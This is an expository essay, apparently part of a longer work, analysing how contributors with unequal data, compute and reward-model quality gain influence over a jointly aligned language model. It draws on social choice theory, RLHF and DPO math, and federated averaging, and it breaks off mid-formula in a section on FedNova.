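# Whose preferences win when contributors to a jointly aligned AI model have unequal resources

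## How several parties align one model, and what influence means

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it again to bring its answers closer to what people want, a stage called alignment. Most alignment methods rely on people who read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. One company can collect these judgments and run the training alone, or several organisations can align a model together, though they rarely bring the same amount of data, computing power or skill. A contributor here is any person, group or organisation that supplies judgments, computing power, reward models or money.

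If the contributors disagree about how the model should answer, its answers will reflect some contributors' preferences more than others'. This raises a factual question about which contributors gain influence and how, and a moral question about which of them should. Proofs and experiments can settle much of the factual question but not the moral one, although it is hard to argue well about who should have influence without knowing who has it.

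### From judgments to a trained model

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the response a person judged better and the one they rejected. People cannot compare every possible pair of responses, so developers use these records to train a reward model that scores a response to a given prompt. The reward model is usually a language model with an altered final layer.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response $y$ has score $r(y)$ and its rival $y'$ has score $r(y')$, the probability that a person picks $y$ is

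$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of $\log(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))})$, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Each comparison adds one term to the sum, and that term does not identify who made the comparison.

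*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When annotators really disagree, fitting one score to everybody's choices does more than estimate. It combines their preferences, much as a voting rule does, although nobody had to choose it for that purpose.

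The reward model then trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Training raises the expected score but charges for moving away from the model it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. (Halpern and colleagues write $1/\beta$ where this formula has $\beta$.) In the ideal case, the solution is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A score gap of 1 between two responses multiplies their relative odds by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. Small differences in how the reward model combined people's judgments can therefore produce large differences in what the model writes.

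### Training without gathering the data

All of this assumes that somebody holds all the preference data, which is often impossible. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) cites data-protection law and limits on moving data across borders as reasons preference data stay where people produced them.

Federated learning is the standard way round this. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it at Google for mobile phones. A server sends the current model to a selection of devices. Each device trains its copy on its own data for a number of local steps and sends back the updated copy, and the server averages the copies into a new shared model. Then the cycle repeats. In their method, FedAvg, the average gives contributor $k$ the weight $n_k/n$, its share of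 all the training examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't always work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was better than either model if both had started from the same point, but bad if they had started from different random points. This is why every round of FedAvg begins from a common model. Contributors to FedAvg keep their data, but they still have to trust whoever runs the server.

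A federated system could give each contributor its own adapted model, which would make any disagreement much less contentious. According to *Global Federated Learning Strategies*, existing federated methods for preference alignment mostly aim instead for one model that gives everyone the same response.

### A company, a university and a community organisation

Suppose a company, a university and a community organisation want to align one model that will answer questions from the public. The company brings 80,000 comparisons, the university 15,000 and the community organisation 5,000. Their annotators disagree about what a good answer looks like, for example when a user describes a symptom and asks what to do. The company's annotators favour a short, cautious answer that sends the user to a doctor. The university's favour a long one that sets out the evidence and its gaps. The community organisation's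 want plain, practical advice, including what the user can do at home and where to find free care nearby.

The easiest option is for the three to pool their labels in one dataset and train one reward model on it. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OpenAssistant project gathered its data centrally in this way. Annotation volume directly affects training, because 80 of every 100 terms in the training sum come from the company. A contributor's own compute hardly matters, because one party runs the training for everyone. All three share the same reward model, and if it is weak, it will fit everyone's labels poorly, though not necessarily equally poorly.

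Alternatively, the three can train locally and merge the results. Wu and colleagues have each user's device train a small model that picks the better of two responses. The server takes a weighted average of these models, uses it to label new pairs of responses, and trains the language model on those labels. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) merges at a later stage. Each contributor trains a copy of the language model, using reward models to score its responses for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the server then averages the copies.

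The two averages can use different weights. With the same data, the community organisation would get a weight of 5% under FedAvg in its original form and a third under FIRM's plain average. The difference comes from the choice of formula.

Compute matters during local training. A contributor needs hardware that can train a model and is available when the server requests an update. McMahan and colleagues note that phones typically join only when they are charging and on an unmetered connection, and that speakers of American and British English will probably charge their phones at different hours. The number of local steps can also differ. With the same settings everywhere, the company would take sixteen steps for each one the community organisation takes, because it has more data.

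The third possibility is to leave all the training to the server and ask the contributors only for scores. In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), the server's policy writes responses, each group scores them with a local model of its preferences, and the server combines the scores into one number per response and updates the policy. That number could be the average score, or it could be the lowest, in which case only the least satisfied group's score counts. *APPA*'s own rule gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far.

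A contributor's reward model gives each response one score whether it was trained on 5,000 comparisons or 80,000, so the number of comparisons does not enter the formula directly. It affects the contributor's influence through the quality of the reward model. If the community organisation's reward model tracks its members' preferences poorly, its scores push the policy in no consistent direction, and equal weight in the average gives the organisation little influence. Some designs also filter reward signals by quality. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, a trained router selects the high-quality signals that guide the policy.

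| Arrangement | Annotation volume | Contributors' compute | Reward model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling labels | Sets the share of terms in the training sum | Matters little, since one party trains | One shared model, so its errors reach everyone |
| Merging local updates | Sets the weight in the average, if the rule uses data share | Limits who can take part and how many local steps they take | Shapes each local update before the merge |
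| Combining scores | Acts only through reward model quality | Needed for scoring, much less than for training | Decides whether a contributor's scores carry its preferences |

### Four things that pass for influence

A contributor's nominal weight is the share that the stated rule gives it, such as 5% or a third in the example above. Nominal weights are easy to find and compare, but they can be very misleading. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two groups of annotators of almost equal size, where training without a KL penalty gives the slightly larger group its preferred answer every time.

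Effective influence is how much the final model would change if someone removed or altered a contributor's input. The most direct way to measure it is to make that change and retrain the model. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, describe this "leave-one-out" method for single records, which compares the losses after training with and without the record. To measure the community organisation's influence, an investigator would delete all 5,000 of its comparisons and retrain. Because this requires a full training run for each contributor, researchers often estimate the effect instead. Influence functions, for example, use the model's gradients to calculate how the result would shift if one record counted slightly more or less.

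Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to a reward model. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. Influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors did. In the original data, human annotators found that 47 of 100 comparisons flagged by the method were mislabelled. The method can therefore find labels that matter, but it measures their effect on a validation set, a sample of comparisons that the investigator chooses as the standard. When contributors disagree, that choice is not neutral, because a label that makes the reward model worse on the company's validation set could make it better on the community organisation's.

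Removing contributors one at a time also fails when two of them supply the same data. Deleting either changes almost nothing, so both appear to have no influence even when the pair together determines the outcome. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by averaging a contributor's effect over many possible subsets of the others, but they require far more computation. Measuring influence also conflicts with privacy. Differential privacy, the usual formal guarantee, requires that a published result barely depend on any single record, while an influence score measures that dependence. Fu and colleagues find that adding the required noise often destroys the ranking of records that the scores were meant to provide. Contributors who chose federated training to protect their data may therefore struggle to find out how much those data influenced the model.

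An alignment score measures how closely the final model matches one group's preferences. Srewa and colleagues compare the model's answers to survey questions with the answers they expect from each group, then report the average over groups and the figure for the worst-served group. (The expected answers come from a predictive model trained on surveys, so the scores inherit whatever that model gets wrong.)

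Decision rights are formal powers to make decisions about the data, the aggregation rule, the training run or the release. A contributor can hold them without supplying any comparisons. In APPA, whoever runs the server chooses the average, minimum or adaptive rule, and so decides which groups the training will favour.

### Being served without having influence

These four can differ, and the difference between alignment score and effective influence is the easiest to overlook. For example, the community organisation and the company might both want short sentences and everyday words when a user asks how to fill in a form. If the model already learns to answer that way from the company's labels, deleting the community organisation's 5,000 comparisons would hardly change those answers. The organisation would have a high alignment score on such questions but almost no influence. If the company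 later changed its mind, the organisation's score would fall, and its comparisons might do little to prevent that.

Political theorists who study voting distinguish power from luck. In Brian Barry's definitions, as set out in *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005), power is a person's ability to change outcomes in the direction they want, and luck is their chance of getting what they want without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) splits a voter's probability of getting the result it voted for (success) into two parts, the probability of being crucial to that result (decisiveness) and the probability of getting it without being crucial. A well-known formula converts success directly into decisiveness, but the paper proves that it holds for every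 voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. Contributors to a model don't meet that condition because their preferences come in clusters, so a high alignment score is weak evidence that a contributor's own input produced it.

Power in Barry's sense is also narrower than effective influence, because it counts only changes in the direction the contributor wanted. Careless labels also change a model, but they may move it away from what the contributor wanted.

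Arash Abizadeh disputes the split between power and luck. He argues that a member of a lasting majority has more power than a member of a lasting minority, because others are ready to act with that person. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, reply with a case in which 2,000,001 white voters always outvote 1,000,000 black voters on white supremacy. The white voters as a group decide every result, yet no single voter on either side could change one. They argue that an individual white voter has more power only if we imagine other people's votes changing too, which is the wrong comparison. Similarly, a man who prays for rain only when it is forecast will usually see rain afterward, but he has no power over the weather. For a shared model, this suggests measuring a contributor's influence by changing that contributor's input while holding everyone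 else's fixed. It also suggests measuring blocs of like-minded contributors together, since a bloc can be decisive even when none of its members is.

Lukes and Haglund raise a different objection. They argue that chance alone cannot plausibly explain outcomes that repeatedly match someone's interests, and that calling this luck hides the earlier choices that led to it. This seems true of shared models at least some of the time. If the company wrote the annotation guidelines that the university's annotators follow, the university's labels will tend to agree with the company's, so retraining without the company's own labels will understate the company's effect on the model. A retraining experiment measures effective influence by taking the existing data as given, but decision rights partly determine what those data contain.

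### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis can calculate effective influence exactly for a given aggregation rule, but only for idealised contributors. Halpern and colleagues, for instance, derive one central result by assuming that the population's true preferences are known and that each response's score can be set independently. Controlled experiments drop some of those assumptions. Researchers vary a contributor's data, compute or weight, retrain the model and compare the results, which makes these experiments the best source on both effective influence and alignment scores. But the contributors tend to be stand-ins for real ones. Srewa and colleagues use countries and demographic groups from opinion surveys, and their models have 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

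Records of who supplied feedback to real models can show how many annotators there were, where they lived and how many comparisons they made. These figures approximate contributors' nominal weight but do not show how much those contributors affected the model. The histories of participatory projects and consortia are the main evidence on decision rights, because they show who chose the questions, who could veto a release and who paid. Unless a project also trained a model without the public's input, its history cannot show how much that input changed the result.

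## What theory says about annotation volume

When contributors pool their labels, the training formula determines how much weight each contributor's preferences get. For a single pair of responses, these weights can be calculated exactly.

Call the responses A and B. Contributor $k$ supplies $n_k$ of the $n$ comparisons between them, and its annotators pick A with probability $P_k$. Training has one quantity to adjust, the gap $d = r(A) - r(B)$ between the two scores. With $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ for the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, the expected training loss is

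$$-\sum_k n_k \left[ P_k \log \sigma(d) + (1 - P_k) \log (1 - \sigma(d)) \right]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sum_k n_k (\sigma(d) - P_k) = 0$, and therefore

$$\sigma(d) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} P_k$$

The fitted probability is the average of the contributors' own probabilities, each weighted by its share of the comparisons. Suppose A is the company's short, cautious answer and B is the plain, practical one. If the company's annotators always pick A and everyone else's always pick B, the reward model's fitted probability that A wins is 80%.

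The number of people in each group doesn't affect this weighting. If 40 full-time annotators produced the company's 80,000 comparisons and 500 members produced the community organisation's 5,000, the annotators together would still have sixteen times as much weight as the members.

Influence also depends on a contributor's share of the labels for this particular pair, so small contributors can gain influence by concentrating their labels. If the company and the university spread their labels evenly over 100 topics, each topic gets 800 comparisons from the company and 150 from the university. If the community organisation puts all 5,000 of its comparisons into questions about free care, it supplies 84% of the labels on that topic.

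In practice the topics are linked, because one set of parameters scores every response to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme consequence, which Ge and co-authors proved for reward models that are linear in fixed features. Even if every annotator prefers one response to another, the fitted model can rank the two in the opposite order, because comparisons elsewhere in the dataset have more influence on the shared parameters. A contributor with many labels on other topics can therefore affect answers on a topic it never labelled.

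### From a share to a policy

The reward model in the example has learned an 80/20 split. What the policy does with it depends on beta, the strength of the KL penalty. If contributors always choose their own favourite and the majority supplies a share $w$ of the comparisons, the fitted score gap is $\log(w/(1-w))$. Putting that into the formula for the ideal policy, with a starting model that is equally likely to write either response, gives

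$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{d/\beta} = \left( \frac{w}{1-w} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

At beta 1 the policy reproduces the shares. Below that, it exaggerates them.

| Majority's share of comparisons | Its response at beta 1 | At beta 0.5 | At beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The 60/40 row is the most worrying. A contributor with 40% of the data would probably expect to see its preferred answer fairly often, but at beta 0.1 the model would give that answer about once in 59 times. Whoever sets beta therefore has considerable influence over how much a majority counts, even though beta looks like a technical setting unrelated to contributors.

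These figures assume a reward model that fits the data perfectly, training that reaches the optimum, and a neutral starting model. If the starting model already favours B by nine to one, the odds above fall by a factor of nine. At beta 1 the company would get its answer only 31% of the time despite its 80% share, while at beta 0.1 the starting model's bias would make almost no difference.

A small contributor can still win if the larger one's annotators don't choose consistently. Suppose the company supplies 80% of the annotations, but its annotators only mildly prefer A and pick it 60% of the time, while everyone else always picks B. The pooled probability for A is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so the 20% minority wins. Once the company's annotators pick A more than 62.5% of the time, A wins however strongly the minority prefers B, because the minority's annotators already pick B every time.

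Some developers magnify the majority before training begins. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority vote. If 80% of the judgments favour A, it wins about 90% of the majority votes with three randomly drawn annotators per pair and 94% with five.

### More than two responses

With three or more responses, a single set of scores usually cannot match every pairwise percentage. Training instead matches averages, so that each response's fitted probability of beating a randomly drawn rival equals the observed frequency with which it does so. That frequency is the response's Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives candidates credit for every rival they are ranked above. The reward model therefore ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores, provided it can give each response its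 own score. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

Suppose all three answers to the symptom question are compared, and the company and the university both rank the practical answer second. The community organisation ranks it first and the university's long answer second. If the company, the university and the community organisation supply 80, 15 and 5% of the labels, and all pairings are equally frequent, the company's cautious answer beats a random rival 80% of the time, the practical answer 52.5% and the long answer 17.5%. The community organisation's favourite therefore finishes well ahead of the university's, although the university supplied three times as many labels. The difference is entirely due to the company's second choice, which makes this a case of luck in Barry's sense.

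The Borda rule tends to favour compromises, and a compromise is not always what people would have been happiest with. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user who want a summary. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the remaining type slightly prefers medium ones:

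| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda score. It beats each rival only about 50.3% of the time, but the effect on the policy is large. At beta 0.1, a policy trained on the true averages would write a medium summary less than 2% of the time, compared with about 36% for one trained on the pooled comparisons.

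Shirali and colleagues prove their result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still follows the Borda rule.

A response's Borda score also depends on which other responses it is compared with. In another of their examples, with two equally common types of user, raising one response's share of the sampled candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. Nobody's preferences change, and the reversal would persist with unlimited data. Similarly, according to Halpern and colleagues, adding paraphrases of one answer to the candidates can change the scores of all the others. A contributor that generates the candidate responses can therefore influence the outcome without labelling anything, and counting each party's labels would not reveal that influence.

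### How much strength of feeling gets lost

Each label records which response the annotator preferred, but not how strongly. People choose more consistently when they care more, so the labels together carry some information about intensity, but this information fades as preferences get stronger. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much this can reduce average utility. They study the standard two-stage training described earlier, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and 2 means it may achieve only half.

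In their model each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\eta$ (the paper calls it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty) sets how reliably people choose the response they like better. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The bound is about 1.08 when $\eta$ is 1 and about 2.5 when $\eta$ is 5. More data does not lower it, since it holds even with infinitely many comparisons.

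The proof uses a minority with a strong preference. In it, $\eta$ is 5, and 11% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 89% get nothing from the special response and 0.05 from each of the others. The special response gives an average utility of about 0.11 and the others about 0.04, but every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, so an algorithm can only guess which response has the higher average.

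RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a KL penalty, its distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, twice the minimum, and at most of order $\eta^2$. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), reaches the minimum. It looks for a policy whose responses no other permitted policy's would beat more than half the time, without assigning scores.

When the policy has to stay near its starting model, the guarantee for RLHF gets much worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$. In the example behind this result, a tiny minority comes out ahead, so annotation volume does not protect the majority. Most comparisons are against a popular third response that the starting model rarely writes. The minority's favourite does slightly better against that response than the majority's second choice does, so it gets the higher score. Because the policy can't move far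 enough to produce the popular response often, training puts nearly all the probability on the minority's favourite.

In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that diverse preferences do not usually make RLHF break down. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to write. If the two distributions match, RLHF with a limit on extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant. If they differ, then in a representative regime the distortion grows roughly as $\eta$ times the logarithm of the largest mismatch. A response that is 1,000 times more common in one distribution than in the other contributes a factor of about 7, which is far from exponential.

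For a shared model, the reply suggests collecting comparisons of responses that the starting model would write. This is harder when contributors bring old datasets built from other models' outputs, as many probably will.

Neither paper settles which contributors win, however, because distortion measures average welfare loss, and one contributor can do very badly even when distortion is low. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows formally that when RLHF misses the policy with the highest average welfare, people whose preferences line up with the gap between that policy and the one RLHF produces lose, while people whose preferences point the other way gain.

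*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group in a list at once, even if the groups overlap. It does this by letting the policy give different answers to different groups, which requires knowing which groups a user belongs to when the user asks. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF.

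In this design, supplying more data gives a group a more accurate result but does not let it override a smaller group. The error in each group's guarantee shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of users sampled from that group, so a group with 5,000 users would have an error bound about four times as large as one with 80,000. Whether that would satisfy the community organisation depends on whether it wants its own members served well or wants to change what everybody is told.

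### Making the result proportional

Kim and colleagues keep a single policy for everyone and try to make it reflect the shares. They start from the near-tie described earlier, where NLHF, like unpenalised RLHF, always gives the slightly larger group its answer. If a few evaluators change sides, the policy flips from always writing one response to always writing the other.

They propose two axioms. Population-proportional alignment requires the policy to produce each group's favourite response with a probability of at least $\alpha$ times the group's share of the population, where $\alpha$ is above zero and $\alpha = 1$ would be perfect proportionality. Population-bounded manipulability caps the probability that a group can secure for its favourite by misreporting its preferences. The cap rises linearly with the group's true share and reaches 1 only if the group is the whole population. RLHF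 and NLHF violate both axioms, no matter how weak the constants make them.

A simple rule, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, satisfies both perfectly. It picks an evaluator at random and outputs that person's favourite response. But pairwise data do not show how many people have each favourite. Suppose half the evaluators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. If half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B instead, every pair still splits 50–50, but A is nobody's favourite. No algorithm given only the percentages can distinguish these populations. Kim and colleagues also show that with $M$ responses, no such algorithm can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$.

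Their algorithm works with upper limits instead. People whose favourite is $y_i$ choose it in every comparison, so their share cannot be larger than $y_i$'s worst pairwise result, $u_i$. The policy then writes each response in proportion to its limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With two responses this is exactly proportional, so an 80/20 split in the data stays 80/20 in the policy. In the three-answer example, the worst results are 80% for the cautious answer, 20% for the practical one and 15% for the long one. Dividing each by their sum gives about 70%, 17% and 13%. The company and the university each get 87% of their proportional share, and the community organisation gets more than three times its share, again because of the company's second choice.

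Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a randomly drawn film 78% of the time, but its $\alpha$ was zero, meaning at least one group's favourite never appeared. The proportional algorithm reached an $\alpha$ of 0.49 and won 60% of the time. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because no rule can be proportional in this sense and also always choose a response that beats every other by majority. A tunable version of the algorithm moves smoothly between the two goals.

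The results on language models are much weaker. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on simulated preferences among ten colours, and $\alpha$ rose from zero under DPO to only 0.09. In two tests on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the responses, $\alpha$ rose from 0.13 to 0.14 and from 0.38 to 0.50. This shows that the method can run on a language model, but a group that gets 9% of its proportional share is still far from proportional representation.

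A consortium may not need the algorithm, because the difficulty comes from anonymous data and a consortium normally knows which contributor supplied each label. The three organisations could fit a separate reward model to each contributor's data and pick one at random for each user question, with whatever probabilities they agree on. Keeping track of individual annotators also helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preference types in a population, but one is not.

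A population-proportional algorithm weights contributors by how many comparisons they supply, so if the company supplies 80% of the comparisons, it counts as 80% of the population. The algorithm stops training from turning that share into 99.9999%, but this is no justification for the 80% share itself.

### Who gains from misreporting

All of this assumes that contributors report honestly. A contributor that knows how its labels will be combined may do better by lying, for instance by telling its annotators to always choose the response it favours instead of using their own judgment.

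Suppose two sides disagree about which of two responses is better, honest annotators pick their own side's favourite 70% of the time, and beta is 0.1. The table uses the formulas above to give the probability that the policy produces a contributor's favourite.

| Contributor's share | Everyone honest | Only this contributor exaggerates | Both sides exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
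| 40% | 17% | 96% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 83% | 99.99% | 98% |
| 80% | 99.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A contributor with an 80% share can move the pooled percentage by 24 points, while one with a 5% share can move it by 1.5. But a large minority has the strongest incentive to misreport its preferences, because the biggest contributor already gets its way and the smallest cannot move the total enough to matter. If the other side also misreports, though, that minority ends up with 1.7%, down from the 17% it had when everyone was honest.

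*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the general problem of labelers misreporting their preferences. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can do better by misreporting. The paper shows that existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to help the worst-served group.

One of the paper's examples has two labelers and two actions. Action $a$ is worth 0.5 to each labeler, and action $b$ is worth 0.75 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2. If both report honestly, $a$ has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. But if labeler 1 pretends to dislike the feature of $a$ that labeler 2 values, the apparent total for $a$ falls to 0.5 and the method picks $b$. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the value the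 policy could have had by overstating a preference about something nobody really cares about.

Their theorems give every labeler the same amount of data and equal weight, so they do not directly compare large contributors with small ones. If we add weights to the example, a labeler with more than two thirds of the weight gets $b$ by reporting honestly, and one with between 40% and two thirds gets it by telling the lie above. A smaller labeler needs a bigger lie. With 5% of the weight, it must claim to dislike the other's feature more than 18 times as strongly as it likes its own.

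Whether a small contributor can gain influence by exaggerating its preferences depends on how the contributors combine their preferences. If they pool their labels, exaggeration doesn't help, because each label counts once however strongly the annotator feels. If the server instead averages separately fitted scores, a contributor can inflate its own scores unless the server puts everyone's on a common scale. Designs that protect small contributors from being outnumbered may therefore give them more scope to manipulate the result.

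Ruling out manipulation completely can sacrifice much of the achievable welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, which is a third for three organisations. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that under a strategyproof rule, either one voter always decides or the outcome always comes from the same fixed pair of options. The bound describes the worst case, and the loss may be much smaller in real disagreements, but it does rule out a general fix.

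Their own proposal allows a little manipulation in return for better policies. It fits a separate reward model to each labeler's data, accounts for the uncertainty in each model, and takes the median of each parameter across labelers. An extreme report has little effect because making an extreme value more extreme doesn't move the median. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons it supplies. On that bound, the company would have about a quarter as much to gain as the community organisation, if their data covered the possible policies equally well.

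The method assumes that each feature of the policy's behaviour can be adjusted independently of the others, which is a strong assumption for a language model. It also suits large crowds better than small consortia, because part of its welfare loss comes from using a median instead of an average, and the bound on that part falls only as the number of labelers grows. With three contributors, the bound stays large no matter how much data they collect. Since the median counts each contributor once, however much data it supplies, the company would have an obvious reason to register its departments as separate contributors.

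The cap in Kim and colleagues' second axiom is a more modest safeguard. Under their algorithm, a group with share $w$ can never push its favourite above $(1+w)/2$ by lying, which is 90% for the company and 52.5% for the community organisation. Typical gains are far smaller. In the film test, a group that misreported gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF. Under the tunable version of their algorithm, set to still lean towards proportionality, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

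## What theory says about compute in federated training

If the three organisations train locally and merge the results, how much the company's preferences count no longer depends only on its 80% share of the comparisons. It also depends on how many local steps each organisation takes between merges, and a contributor with more computing power can take more steps.

### How extra steps move the merged model

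Suppose a model has one adjustable number that sets how cautious its medical answers are. The company wants it at 1 and the community organisation wants it at 0. The server gives these two contributors equal weight, and the example leaves out the university for now. Each contributor's training loss is half the squared distance between the current value and the value it wants. Each local step therefore closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, and that fraction is the learning rate.

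Training starts at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.01. The community organisation takes one step and returns 0.495, while the company takes four and returns about 0.520. The server averages these to about 0.507, where the next round starts. As the value rises, the company's steps get smaller and the community organisation's get larger. The value settles at about 0.80, where the two updates cancel, and more rounds of training won't bring it back to 0.5.

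Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out the general rule. If contributor $i$ has data share $p_i$ and takes $\tau_i$ local steps per round, FedAvg gives its loss the effective weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_i \tau_i}{\sum_j p_j \tau_j}$$

They call the mismatch with the stated weights "objective inconsistency." For quadratic losses like the ones above, they derive the point where training settles as the learning rate becomes very small. For smooth losses in general, they prove that training approaches a stationary point of the reweighted objective, where its gradient is zero. A neural network can have many such points, so the theorem identifies the objective but not the exact model. The mismatch disappears if everyone takes the same number of steps with the same method. It also disappears if everyone has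 the same loss, so contributors who agree lose nothing when one of them trains for longer.

A higher local learning rate has the same effect as extra steps, because it also lengthens the contributor's update. A contributor that uses its extra compute for larger batches, averaging more comparisons into each step, gets more accurate steps but no more weight.

### Why data volume counts twice

In the original version of FedAvg, every contributor makes the same number of passes, $E$, over its own data, in batches of $B$ examples. Contributor $i$ therefore takes about $\tau_i = E n_i / B$ steps. Since its data share $p_i$ is also proportional to $n_i$, the effective weight is

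$$w_i = \frac{n_i^2}{\sum_j n_j^2}$$

Squaring the nominal weights of 80, 15 and 5% gives 6,400, 225 and 25. As shares of their total, these are effective weights of about 96.2, 3.4 and 0.4%. The community organisation's effective weight is therefore about a thirteenth of its nominal 5%.

The KL penalty magnifies this further. Suppose the organisations merge locally trained reward models, and the company always prefers one response while the other two organisations always prefer the alternative. The merged model gives the company's response a 96.2% chance of winning. At beta 0.5, the ideal policy produces that response 99.8% of the time, compared with 94% if the organisations had pooled their labels. With two contributors, squaring their shares has exactly the same effect on the policy as halving beta.

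Switching to a plain average does not remove the effect. Each organisation would have a nominal weight of a third, but if all made the same number of passes over their data, those with more data would still take more training steps. The effective weights would be 80%, 15% and 5%, so a community organisation with the least data would get 5% even if it had negotiated an equal say.

Squaring also favours large blocs. If the university and the community organisation trained as one contributor, their combined weight would rise from 3.8% to 5.9%. If the company registered two equal departments, its total weight would fall to 92.8%, so it would have an incentive to remain a single contributor, whereas the median rule described earlier gives it an incentive to split.

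### Equal data, unequal compute

Now suppose all three have the same number of comparisons, but the company has four times the computing power of each of the others. The server gives everyone the same fixed time per round, so the company completes four steps while each of the others completes one. The effective weights are 4:1:1, or about 67%, 17% and 17%.

If the university and the community organisation prefer the same response, they have two thirds of the data but one third of the weight. At beta 0.1, the ideal policy would produce the company's response 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all three took equal steps. The company's response becomes the more likely one once the company has more than twice the compute of each of the others. This assumes the company doesn't use compute to generate extra labels, which would raise its data share as well.

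### Dividing by the number of steps

The simplest remedy is to make everyone take the same number of steps, but then fast contributors sit idle while slow ones finish. Wang and colleagues propose a method called FedNova, which lets contributors train for as long as they can and divides each update by its number of steps before averaging. If $\Delta_i$ is contributor $i$'s total change to the model in a round, the server applies

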